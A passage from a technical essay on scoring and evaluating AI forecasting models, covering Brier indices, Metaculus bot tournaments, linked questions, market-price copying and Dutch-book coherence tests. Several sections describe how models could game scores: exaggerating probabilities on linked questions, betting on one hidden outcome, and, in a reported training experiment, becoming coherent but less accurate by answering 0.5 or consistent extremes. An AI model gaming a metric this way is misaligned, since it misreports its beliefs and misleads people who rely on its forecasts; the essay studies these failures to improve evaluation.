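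Models join at different times and answer different questions, so the organisers adjust the scores for difficulty. On the main leaderboard, they take each model's Brier score on a market question and subtract the Brier loss of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price was 0.7 and the event happened, the market's loss was 0.09. A model that forecast 0.8 had a loss of 0.04, so its adjusted score is −0.05. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates how much of each score is due to the forecaster and how much to the question. A forecaster can't change the market's loss and has almost no influence on the estimated difficulty of a dataset question, so honest reporting remains the best strategy. Subtracting the market's loss also removes luck that a forecaster shares with the market, but not the extra luck of a forecaster whose probabilities were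 more extreme than the market's.

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √loss), where the loss is the average adjusted loss plus a constant. Always answering 0.5 gives an unadjusted index of 50, and a perfect forecaster gets 100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* notes that the conversion leaves the ranking unchanged. The index isn't itself proper, as the institute agreed when a reader pointed this out. On a single question, the unadjusted index is 100 times the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is the improper rule from the die example.

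Links between questions determine how much this matters. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 questions a true probability of 0.6. Its expected index is:

| Report on every question | Independent questions | All answers the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 51 | 52 |
| 1 | 37 | 60 |

With independent questions, the average loss hardly varies, so taking its square root makes little difference to the best report. But when the questions all have the same answer, a forecaster can raise its expected index by exaggerating, that is, by reporting probabilities more extreme than the ones it believes. A developer who trained a model to maximise its expected index on linked questions could therefore teach it to exaggerate.

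The index is also hard to compare across dates. Dominus shows that the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed. The formula's constant is the market's average loss, which rose as harder questions resolved.

### Metaculus' bot tournaments

Three times a year, Metaculus holds a $50,000 tournament for forecasting bots with 300 to 500 questions. It also runs two-week contests with about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes. In spring 2026, Metaculus ranked 173 bots on 297 questions by their summed peer scores. To get a bot's peer score on a question, Metaculus subtracts the bot's log loss from the other bots' average log loss and multiplies the result by 100, so higher scores are better. Only the forecast standing at one set time counts. Since a bot can't change its rivals' losses, honest reports give it the best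 expected total.

Metaculus's standard rules, which apply unless a contest's page says otherwise, base prizes on the square of each forecaster's total score. Squaring rewards variance, because the expected square of a total is the square of its mean plus its variance.

Suppose a bot's rivals all report 0.5 on the eleven questions in the election example, and the bot moves its own reports from 0.5 to 0.6. This lowers its expected score by 22 points, but the false reports still raise its expected squared total if it expects fewer than about 790 points from the rest of the tournament. If the eleven questions were independent, that threshold would be about 110 points. The top ten bots in spring 2026 each had more than 3,700 points, so misreporting in this way would not have helped them, though it could have helped lower-ranked bots. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allows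 each developer only one prize-eligible bot, which at least prevents a developer from entering one bot that favors A and another that favors B.

In 2024, Metaculus proposed formulas for giving linked questions less weight. One of its examples is a set of questions about whether each of 15 countries will confirm infections with a strain of mpox. If the disease spreads, many of the answers will be yes. For a group of N logically related questions, such as whether GDP growth will exceed 2%, 3% or 4%, each question gets a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1):

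| Questions in the group | Weight of each | Weight of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.9 |

When Metaculus repeats a question, it gives the question a weight of 1/2 the second time, 1/3 the third time, and so on. For questions that are merely similar, the staff use their judgement to set the weights. They planned to set the weights when questions launched, which keeps the score proper because the weights can't depend on the outcomes.

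About 60% of the questions in that tournament received a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Applying the weights moved one bot from 13th place to 6th, mainly because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms now counted as one and a half. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions.

Metaculus also found that a ranking can be distorted by questions that resolve early. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen within ten years, and each has a 20% chance of resolving yes. After one year, about two will have resolved, both yes. On those two, a forecaster who said 20% has an average Brier loss of 0.64, compared with 0.25 for one who said 50%. After ten years, the first forecaster's average is 0.16 and the second's is still 0.25. Metaculus therefore left questions that resolved early out of its analysis until their scheduled date. ForecastBench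 may have the same problem, since it updates its leaderboard nightly as questions resolve. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest time horizons.

Bots also have to allow for organisers' mistakes, which can greatly worsen a log score. If organisers record the wrong answer to 2% of questions, a bot that believes an event has a probability of 0.1% should report about 2.1%, because its forecast is scored against the recorded answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* cites error rates of 1–5% for questions resolved with an AI search tool. Metaculus resolves the questions in its two-week contests automatically.

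### Questions with only one winner

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, which takes yes/no questions from prediction markets and groups them under events. For example, the event "Who will win the NBA championship?" has a question for each team. Only one team can win, but in other events, such as which people the president will meet this year, several answers can be yes. Models receive news and current market prices, give a probability for every question, and can update these probabilities at set times before the event resolves.

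The paper's data set contains 72,136 questions but only 1,367 events, or about 53 questions per event. The number of events is a better measure of how much evidence there is. Someone who knows nothing about basketball and gives each of the 30 teams a 1/30 probability of winning the championship has an average Brier loss of 0.032, compared with 0.25 for someone who gives a coin toss a probability of 0.5. An organiser who averaged over questions instead of events would make the basketball forecaster look very skilled, and would give the championship 30 times the weight of an event with one question.

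The additivity proof still holds when answers exclude one another, so a summed Brier score rewards an honest probability for every team. Calibration, which Prophet Arena also reports, can be misleading here. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events to which it gives 10% happen 10% of the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes an imaginary papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated, because one in 100 becomes pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites and about 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five wins, so 20% of its 10% forecasts come true and it looks badly calibrated. Yet its summed Brier loss is lower, at 0.85 compared with 0.99 for the first forecaster.

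### How much a thousand linked questions are worth

To compare two forecasters, an organiser can calculate the difference between their scores on each question and average the differences. If there are n questions and every pair of differences has a correlation of ρ, the average is only as reliable as one from

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. For 1,000 questions this gives:

| Correlation between score differences | Equivalent number of independent questions |
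|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 91 |
| 0.03 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 10 |

A correlation of ρ = 0.03 between questions would be very hard to notice in any one pair, but it makes 1,000 questions only about as informative as a few dozen independent ones. Adding more questions hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent questions can't rise above 1/ρ, or about 33 in this case.

The correlation in the formula is between score differences, so it depends on which forecasters the organiser compares. In the election example, suppose one forecaster reports 0.5 for every policy and another reports 0.6. Whether the second does better depends mostly on who wins. The score differences have a correlation of 0.64, so ten policies are worth about 1.5 independent questions and 1,000 policies about 1.6. If the second forecaster instead reports 0.4 or 0.6 at random for each policy, the correlations are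 negative as often as positive and tend to cancel out, so ten policies are worth about ten independent questions.

No fixed set of weights can be right for both comparisons. Metaculus' formula counts a group of 15 questions as 3.8 questions, which is correct if the score differences have a correlation of about 0.2. That is still a better guess than counting them as 15.

Organisers can also allow for links between questions when they calculate error bars. The usual method is to group questions that share a cause into clusters, add up the score differences within each cluster, and calculate the uncertainty from the variation between cluster totals. Someone has to decide which questions belong together, and a question can have several causes. The method also needs many clusters. If all the questions depend on one election, there is only one cluster, so the method can't estimate the uncertainty.

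Many evaluations don't resample linked questions together when they estimate uncertainty. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested their forecasting system on 322 markets at five dates each and counted these as 1,610 questions. They resampled the questions individually, as the original ForecastBench paper had. In the extreme case where a model's advantage or disadvantage on a market was the same at all five dates, the true standard error would be 2.2 times the one they calculated. OpenAI's o3 model did worse than the market price (p = 0.0016), but with that larger standard error the difference would no longer be statistically significant.

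### Betting on one hidden variable

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, by Paleka, Goel and colleagues, argues that linked questions can put an overconfident model at the top of a benchmark. In its example, a model has to forecast 2025 US politics in September 2024, before the presidential election. The model's best chance of an outstanding score is to pick an election winner and answer every question as if that result were certain.

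Their appendix gives a simple mathematical version, similar to Frongillo and colleagues' example of a hidden bias but with the log score. A hidden fair coin toss sets the probability of heads for all later tosses to either 2/3 or 1/3. A forecaster that always says 2/3, or always says 1/3, has an expected loss per toss of 0.64 if it guessed the bias correctly and 0.87 if it didn't, for an average of 0.75. The honest forecaster says 1/2 and loses 0.69 on every toss, but it beats both others only if between 41.5% and 58.5% of the tosses are heads. The chance of this is about 14% with ten tosses and 4% with 100.

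This can happen even if no model gambles on purpose. Suppose a developer tests eleven models on the election and its ten policies. The models put A's chance of winning at 25%, 30% and so on up to 75%, and each correctly calculates the policy probabilities from its election probability. If A wins, the model that said 75% will usually come first, with an average Brier loss of about 0.12. If B wins, the model that said 25% will usually come first, with the same loss. The developer will probably choose the winner for the next election, where its expected loss is 0.29. The model that said 50% finished in the middle, although its expected loss would be only 0.25.

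Paleka and colleagues left open whether language models bet in this way, but they doubted that the models of 2025 were consistent enough to make the same assumption on every linked question, as the strategy requires. Later evidence is indirect. Alur and colleagues found that models tend to be too cautious on single questions, for instance forecasting 0.6 when 0.85 would be right, and they correct this with a formula that pushes forecasts towards 0 and 1. A gambler would do the opposite of hedging like this, but the caution doesn't rule out a shared bias across linked questions. Developers could also make a model overconfident by fitting such a correction to questions that shared a few lucky outcomes.

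There is better evidence that luck affects rankings. In the 2024 tournament, one of Metaculus' own bots ranked 40th among the bots but had the best score against a team of professional forecasters. One reason was that it lost 383 points on a question about a music award, after giving the eventual winner a 1% chance. The professionals hadn't answered that question, so it didn't count in the comparison with them. In spring 2026, the first-placed bot averaged 18.9 points per question, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.2 to 22.6. The tenth averaged 13.9, with an interval of 9.2 to 18.6. Luck may therefore explain much of the order of the top ten, even before allowing for links between questions.

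### Several periods and risk-adjusted scores

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. The forecasts must be made on different dates, not just about different years, because forecasts made in September 2024 about 2025 and 2026 all depend on the same election. In the election example, someone who bets everything on one candidate beats an honest forecaster about half the time. Over ten independent elections, someone who made a similar bet on each would beat the honest forecaster only about 6% of the time.

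However, ten separate periods are hard to find. ForecastBench starts a new round every two weeks, but consecutive rounds share most of their hidden causes. Testing a model on past events provides more periods only if its training data ends before each of them. Paleka and colleagues show that the gap between the end of a model's training data and its release has been shrinking, which leaves a shorter period to test on. They also suggest generating more questions, but concede that an event like the COVID-19 pandemic would affect almost all of them.

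Another of their suggestions comes from finance, where investors judge a fund by its risk as well as its average return. Publishing the spread of a forecaster's scores over several periods would help identify gamblers, but including the spread in the score would give forecasters a new reason to be dishonest. Suppose all the questions in a period have the same answer and a forecaster believes the probability of a yes is 0.8. An honest report has an expected Brier loss of 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.24, while reporting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 whatever happens. If the organiser added the standard deviation to the expected loss, the total would be 0.40 for the honest report and 0.25 for reporting 0.5.

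Fixed weights for near-duplicate questions avoid this problem. They also make it harder to win with one bet if the benchmark has plenty of unrelated questions, but they don't help if nearly all the questions depend on the same event.

### Copying the market price

On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, models receive each market question's price from about ten days before the forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied this price. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then the best model on market questions, repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices.

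In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute cautioned that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to comparing new AI systems with such old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result.

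In August, Dominus found that an entrant would score an index of 70.9 by submitting the market price it was given, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Three quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher than 70.9. ForecastBench also tests its own models with and without the price, and their median index is 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it. Most of these models' performance on market questions therefore comes from the price, and they would score higher if they submitted it unchanged.

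Dominus reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and that none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters because the test actually uses the price on the due date, which is more accurate than the older price in their prompts (average Brier loss of 0.077 versus 0.084).

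The evidence that the superforecasters beat the market is also weaker than it looks. Their average loss was 0.017 lower than the market's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.035. That interval is calculated as if their 57 questions were independent, but they all come from one round, a few months before a US presidential election. If the score differences had a pairwise correlation of only 0.02, the interval would be about 1.5 times as wide and would include zero.

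The Forecasting Research Institute answered some of Dominus' questions. It said that it uses the price on the due date because entrants on the main leaderboard have tools, and that it plans to retire the separate leaderboard for models that receive no price. Dominus acknowledges that the institute had already disclosed the advantage of seeing prices, and mainly objects to how other people use the scores. Dominus recommends marking the copier's score on the leaderboard.

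Subtracting the market's score from each forecaster's score doesn't by itself reveal who is copying the market. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) points out that when everyone answers the same questions, this changes every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. Vaticinus, which develops forecasting systems, measured how much adding a model's forecast to the market price improves predictions of the outcomes. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the models' forecasts improved the log score by about 0.001 nats, with no upward trend. Superforecasters' forecasts improved it by about 0.09 nats in the one round with published human forecasts.

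Systems that search for information may add more. When shown the market price, Alur and colleagues' system had a Brier loss of 0.075 on 76 market questions, compared with 0.096 for the price alone. Without seeing the price, it scored 0.085. On their harder set of markets, the system did worse than the price, but a combination of the two did better than either.

Vaticinus' measure is useful for finding new information, but it doesn't reward honest probabilities. The measure depends on how much the forecasts help a statistical model predict outcomes, and that model can correct for exaggeration. If the model can also give forecasts a negative weight, a forecaster that always reports one minus its true probability, such as 0.2 when it believes 0.8, will score as well as an honest one. Vaticinus therefore recommends publishing the measure alongside the Brier score.

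Copying the market price is compatible with proper scoring. Suppose a model would estimate a probability of 0.4 from its own research, but the market price is 0.7. If the model has good reason to think traders know more than it does, its belief after seeing the price should be close to 0.7, and reporting that is honest. A reader who only wants a good marginal probability gets one, but can't tell whether the model's own estimate was 0.4 or 0.7, or whether it did any research. The score is therefore a poor guide to how the model will do on questions that have no market.

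Metaculus tries to prevent copying by writing new questions for its bots and hiding the human forecasts until the bots have answered. Withholding a market price is less effective when models can search the web, because they may find it themselves. Alur and colleagues therefore blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets.

A model that copies single prices also learns little about how questions are linked. It could copy all eleven prices in the election example and get every marginal right without knowing that the policies depend on the winner. ForecastBench's old combination questions could have revealed this lack of knowledge, because the two single prices don't determine the probability of the combination.

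## Testing language models with guaranteed-profit bets

Combination questions also let an organiser test a forecaster before any outcomes are known. A forecaster whose probabilities contradict one another offers bettors a guaranteed profit, and the organiser can calculate that profit as soon as the forecaster has answered. Researchers have tested language models this way since 2024. They have found that models with more coherent answers usually forecast more accurately, but the test can miss very large errors.

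### De Finetti's theorem

The test is based on a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. As Andrews (2026) states it in *Revealed Rationality*, a list of probabilities is safe from Dutch books if and only if some joint distribution could have produced it.

If a joint distribution produces the list, every bet at the stated prices has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so no set of bets can make a profit in every outcome. The converse has a geometric proof. Each list of probabilities is a point in space, and the coherent lists (those produced by some joint distribution) form a solid shape whose corners are the possible lists of answers. If the stated list lies outside this shape, a plane separates it from the shape, and the slope of the plane gives a set of bets that makes a profit in every outcome.

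Whether a Dutch book exists depends only on the stated probabilities and the logical relations between the events, so the organiser can test for one without knowing the outcomes. Andrews also points out that a list of probabilities that passes this test will pass every other test of coherence on the same answers.

In an experiment with share prices, Andrews and Sarkar divided each stock's next daily return by its standard deviation over the previous 60 trading days and asked a model for the probability that the result would fall in various ranges. In one example, the model gave 0.4000 for between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they fall short by 0.0334.

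A bettor can buy a third of a unit on each narrow range for a total of 0.2611 and sell a third of a unit on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return lands in either narrow range, the winning bet pays exactly what the bettor owes on the wide one, and if it lands elsewhere, none of the bets pay out. The bettor keeps the difference of 0.0111 in every case.

Andrews and Sarkar find the most profitable set of bets with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently:

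profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(yᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 if that event happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The stake bᵢ is negative for a bet against the event. The program finds the stakes that maximize profit in the worst outcome, with a total stake of at most one unit.

The profit is also the list's distance from coherence, meaning the smallest δ for which changing each probability by at most δ could make the list coherent. In the example, raising both narrow ranges by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 gives 0.4111 + 0.3944 = 0.8056, apart from rounding. If the nearest coherent list is correct, a bettor can expect to earn at most δ, the largest gap between the two lists, by staking everything on the question where that gap occurs. The guaranteed profit therefore can't exceed δ. The minimax theorem,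 which allows the maximum and minimum to swap places, shows that the bettor can guarantee δ.

Since the correct probabilities are coherent, a guaranteed profit of δ proves that at least one stated probability is wrong by δ or more.

### The first consistency checks

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) were the first to use betting profits to test language model forecasters, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They wanted a way to evaluate forecasts about distant events, and created 3,000 groups of linked questions that will resolve by 2028.

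They used ten checks, each covering a small group of questions. To measure a violation, they treated the forecaster's probabilities as prices in a log market like Hanson's and calculated the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by changing them. If the forecaster gives p to an event and q to its opposite, that profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

If the prices are 0.5 and 0.6, the trader moves them to about 0.45 and 0.55 and is guaranteed a profit of 0.010. Prices of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total 0.1 away from 1, but the guaranteed profit is 0.057 because the log score penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. Andrews and Sarkar's measure is 0.05 in both cases.

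Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models, using questions from forecasting websites and questions generated from news articles. They asked each question separately. Even o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, gave answers at least as inconsistent as the 0.5 and 0.6 example on 58% of the opposite pairs from forecasting websites.

They then compared each forecaster's violations with its average Brier loss. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters were also less accurate:

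| What the probabilities must satisfy | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| P and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If P implies Q, P is no more probable than Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| "P and Q" lies within the limits set by P and Q | 0.68 | 0.54 |
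| "P or Q" lies within the limits set by P and Q | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P equals its average over Q and not Q | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on a conditional probability best predicted accuracy on the website questions. Although the last check is the definition of a marginal, it predicted accuracy poorly on this measure. A second measure compares violations with the random error of a forecaster that simulates events. On that measure, the last check's correlation was 0.77 for website questions but only 0.06 for news questions, compared with overall correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

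Some of the correlation probably reflects general ability. The models' error rates on a test of college-level knowledge correlated with the same Brier losses at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all the checks together. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may be better at both tasks, and that they tested only a small selection of forecasters.

Checking questions in small groups can also miss contradictions. If a forecaster gives each of three rival candidates a probability of 0.5, any two of those probabilities are coherent, but all three add up to 1.5. Andrews and Sarkar's program detects this contradiction because it considers all the questions at once. But it must list every possible combination of answers, which is impossible for a hundred unrelated yes/no questions.

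### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar chose 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks on each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they showed a model the previous 60 daily returns and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. Those ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and the model gave a probability for each event in a separate session. With all the variations described below, they collected 365,100 answers.

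OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, giving the bettor an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average of 0.199. A model that answered 0.5 to all 14 questions would give the bettor a profit of 0.25, because its probabilities for the four separate ranges would add up to 2.

The profits varied about a hundredfold, but the models' average Brier losses ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Most of that loss was unavoidable, so the narrow range doesn't mean that the models were almost equally skilled. If the scaled returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who knew that distribution would still expect a loss of 0.205. A guaranteed profit has no such unavoidable part, and luck in the outcomes doesn't affect it. Andrews and Sarkar could therefore distinguish 101 of the 105 pairs of models by their profits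 but only 32 by their Brier losses.

The two rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the actual returns in their training data, which could have affected their Brier losses.

The researchers also asked GPT-OSS-120B about single trading days two, five and ten years after the original dates. The average profits were between 0.007 and 0.008. The researchers could calculate these profits years before a Brier loss would be available.

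### How the questions are asked

The remaining experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions about combinations of two stocks' returns, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024, more than the profit in the basic experiment. Extra questions can never lower the profit, since the bettor can ignore them. The researchers therefore also compared question sets of the same size, each with four marginals and four joint events. When some of the joint events added up exactly to one of the marginals, the profit was higher by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

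Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could increase the profit about tenfold. Notes that the user's gut feeling was around 70% or that the user felt optimistic had the largest effect, but even a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70% had a significant effect. This is probably because a suggestion of 70% can raise the probabilities of both an event and its opposite, so that they add up to more than 1. Some relevant information, such as a news headline about the company, also made the answers less coherent.

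Asking all 14 questions in one prompt reduced the profit almost to the level that rounding would produce. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar effect with questions based on ForecastBench. When they asked related questions in separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule allowed a Dutch book on more than half the sets. Within a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for the smaller Gemma 4. Yang and colleagues report that most models on Prophet Arena already handle mutually exclusive and nested questions consistently.

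If a model sees its earlier answers, it can use arithmetic to make later ones consistent with them, even if the earlier ones are wrong. A low guaranteed profit is therefore weaker evidence of good marginal probabilities when the questions share a prompt than when they are asked in separate sessions.

The result also depends on how researchers read a probability from the model. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, a commercial service that answers with probabilities instead of text. They gave both texts that each had exactly one of three possible labels, and asked whether a label applied and, separately, whether it did not.

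| System | Average distance of the two answers' sum from 1 | Average sum |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 |
| Qwen, probability of "yes" as its next word | 0.293 | 0.74 |
| Qwen, probability written out | 0.122 | 1.05 |

The same Qwen model errs in opposite directions under the two methods, so an organiser can't treat either total as a direct measure of the model's underlying probabilities.

Li and colleagues also show that a coherence test can reveal a shared bias in the marginals without knowledge of the correct labels. Exactly one of the three labels applies, so their probabilities should average 1/3. Jev's averaged 0.38, about 0.05 too high. When the researchers asked Jev to choose among all three labels in one question, its probabilities always added up to 1 because the service forces them to.

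### What a profit of zero can hide

Although a guaranteed profit proves that some probability is wrong, a forecaster can avoid one and still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that a forecaster who is certain of one arbitrary outcome is perfectly coherent. In their experiment, such a forecaster could give probability 1 to a return at least one standard deviation above zero and answer all 14 questions accordingly. The bettor's guaranteed profit would then be zero, lower than against any of the 15 models. If returns were normally distributed, the forecaster's expected Brier loss would be 0.48, worse than that of all 15 models and almost twice the 0.25 from always answering 0.5.

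The test also doesn't detect links that are statistical rather than logical. Any answers to the eleven election questions are coherent, so the organiser can only test a forecaster by adding questions about combinations of outcomes or conditional probabilities.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, measured how much error agreement can hide. They described 1,000 small invented populations to the models, with enough information to calculate every probability exactly. In one case, the true probability was 0.694. Jev gave 0.84 when asked a yes/no question and 0.97 when asked to choose between two options. For any two answers to the same question,

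average error = half the gap between the answers + distance from the truth to the range between them.

In this case, the error is 0.065 + 0.146 = 0.211. A coherence test can detect only the first part, which made up between 11% and 52% of the average error across the four systems tested.

The more consistent system wasn't always the more accurate one. Jev's two answers differed by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.06 for Kev, an open model, but Jev's average error was lower, at 0.19 compared with 0.29. Jev was much more coherent than Kev on a different check, which tests whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. A ranking by coherence can therefore depend on which check the organiser chooses.

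*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) provides evidence for the test from newer models, again with known probabilities. For example, a model might read several sources' reports about a claim, along with their track records. In separate calls, it estimates the probability that the claim is true, the probability that one source is careful, and the probability that the claim is true if that source is careful and if it isn't. The other estimates imply a value for the first, by the same formula that gives a policy's marginal probability in the election example.

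The direct and implied probabilities differed by only 1.5 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Within each of the seven models, larger differences went with larger errors (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). Potash notes that part of this correlation is arithmetic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

But a model's answers could agree and still be wrong. When GPT-6.1 Sol's direct and implied probabilities nearly matched, its direct answer was still off by the equivalent of about 6 percentage points near an even chance. A contradiction also doesn't show which answer is less accurate. When the models contradicted themselves, the direct answer was less accurate on average for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the implied answer was less accurate for Claude Haiku 5.5. This is one reason correcting contradictions without losing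 accuracy is harder than finding them, a problem that *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) addresses.

A model that works out each answer separately may report exactly what it concluded and still contradict itself, so incoherence does not show that a model is dishonest.

### When coherence becomes the goal

If an organiser rewards forecasters for giving bettors as little guaranteed profit as possible, the reward is proper but not strictly proper, as defined in the first section. A forecaster with coherent beliefs gets the best possible score by reporting them, but would score just as well with any other coherent set of probabilities.

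The correlations between coherence and accuracy don't remove this problem, because they come from models that weren't trained on the test. Among such models, greater ability probably improves both. A model that reasons well about an election will tend to give its outcome a sensible probability and to give the policies probabilities consistent with it. Training on the test would favour any change that reduces the profit, whether or not it makes the forecasts more accurate.

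Suppose an organiser asks each of the eleven election questions and its opposite. An honest but careless forecaster believes the probability is 0.5 in every case but answers 0.52 each time. Another reports 0.9 for A and 0.82 for every policy, then 0.1 and 0.18 for their opposites.

| Forecaster | Guaranteed profit | Average extra Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| Honest but careless | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Coherent but false | 0 | 0.108 |

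The coherence reward favours the second forecaster, although its extra Brier loss is about 270 times as large.

Paleka and colleagues warned that a model could learn to exploit their checks. For instance, answering 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten checks. When they adjusted a model's answers to remove particular contradictions, its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) found signs of the same problem in existing models. The typical guaranteed profit against the small model Qwen2.5-7B was close to zero, but the model gave nearly every question a probability near 0 or 1. Some of the questions were about invented things, for which 0.5 would have been the honest answer.

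Dragonevskiy also trained a smaller model to reduce the guaranteed profit, and in two of four runs it became more coherent but less accurate. In those runs, it either answered 0.5 to everything or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts. Adding a Brier penalty on questions with known answers largely prevented these failures.

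## Making linked forecasts agree without making them worse

The simplest way to repair contradictory forecasts is to replace the whole list of answers with the nearest coherent list. Mathematicians call this projection.

Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and a forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 1.3. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which is the nearest coherent list as measured by the sum of the squared changes.

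| Winner | Summed Brier loss before | Summed Brier loss after |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Second candidate | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Third candidate | 1.25 | 1.22 |

The loss falls by 0.03 whoever wins, because of Pythagoras' theorem. The three possible results are points on the plane where the coordinates add up to 1. The forecaster's list is a point off that plane, and projection moves it onto the plane at a right angle. Its squared distance to each result therefore falls by the squared length of that move, which is 3 × 0.1² = 0.03.

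This guarantee covers only the total, so a single probability can get worse. If the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, projection has replaced a correct forecast of 0.6 for the first candidate with 0.5. The other two forecasts improve by more than enough to make up for this, but that doesn't help a reader who only wants to know about the first candidate.

The organiser can't avoid this by choosing a different coherent list, because no coherent list that keeps the 0.6 beats the original in every outcome. Even the true probabilities do worse if the second candidate wins, with a loss of 0.86 compared with 0.65 for the incoherent list. A repair that is certain to lower the total loss has to work whichever answer was wrong, so it must make the correct one less accurate.

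### A guarantee for other scores

De Finetti's result covered the Brier score. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extended it to sums of any continuous, strictly proper scores, even if each question uses a different score. For every incoherent list of probabilities, some coherent list has a lower total loss in every logically possible outcome. No other list can match or beat a coherent list in every outcome.

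Their proof also uses projection, but with a distance based on the scoring rule. The distance from a coherent list to the stated one is the extra loss a forecaster would expect from reporting the stated list if the coherent list gave the true probabilities. With log scores, the nearest coherent list in the example is about 0.482, 0.383 and 0.134, and reporting it instead of the stated list lowers the loss by 0.07 nats whoever wins.

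The method used to make forecasts agree has to match the scoring rule. The adjusted probabilities that worked for the Brier score, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, raise the log loss by 0.29 nats if the third candidate wins. If the forecaster had given the third candidate 0.05 instead of 0.2, projection under the Brier score would have lowered that probability to 0, and the log loss would be infinite if that candidate won.

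Schervish and colleagues gave an example showing that the theorem can fail for discontinuous scores. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, found the weakest condition that can replace continuity. The Brier and log scores are continuous, so this problem doesn't affect organisers who use them.

The guarantee holds only if the recorded answers are logically possible and the organiser scores every question in the set. If the organiser mistakenly records wins for both the first and the second candidate, projection raises the summed Brier loss from 0.45 to 0.62. If the organiser scores only the question about the first candidate, projection may make the forecast worse.

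### Reading the forecaster's reasons

When two answers conflict, the reasons behind them may show which to trust more. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Kate Yuan, Rohan Alur and colleagues from MIT and the investment firm Bridgewater trained a language model to use those reasons.

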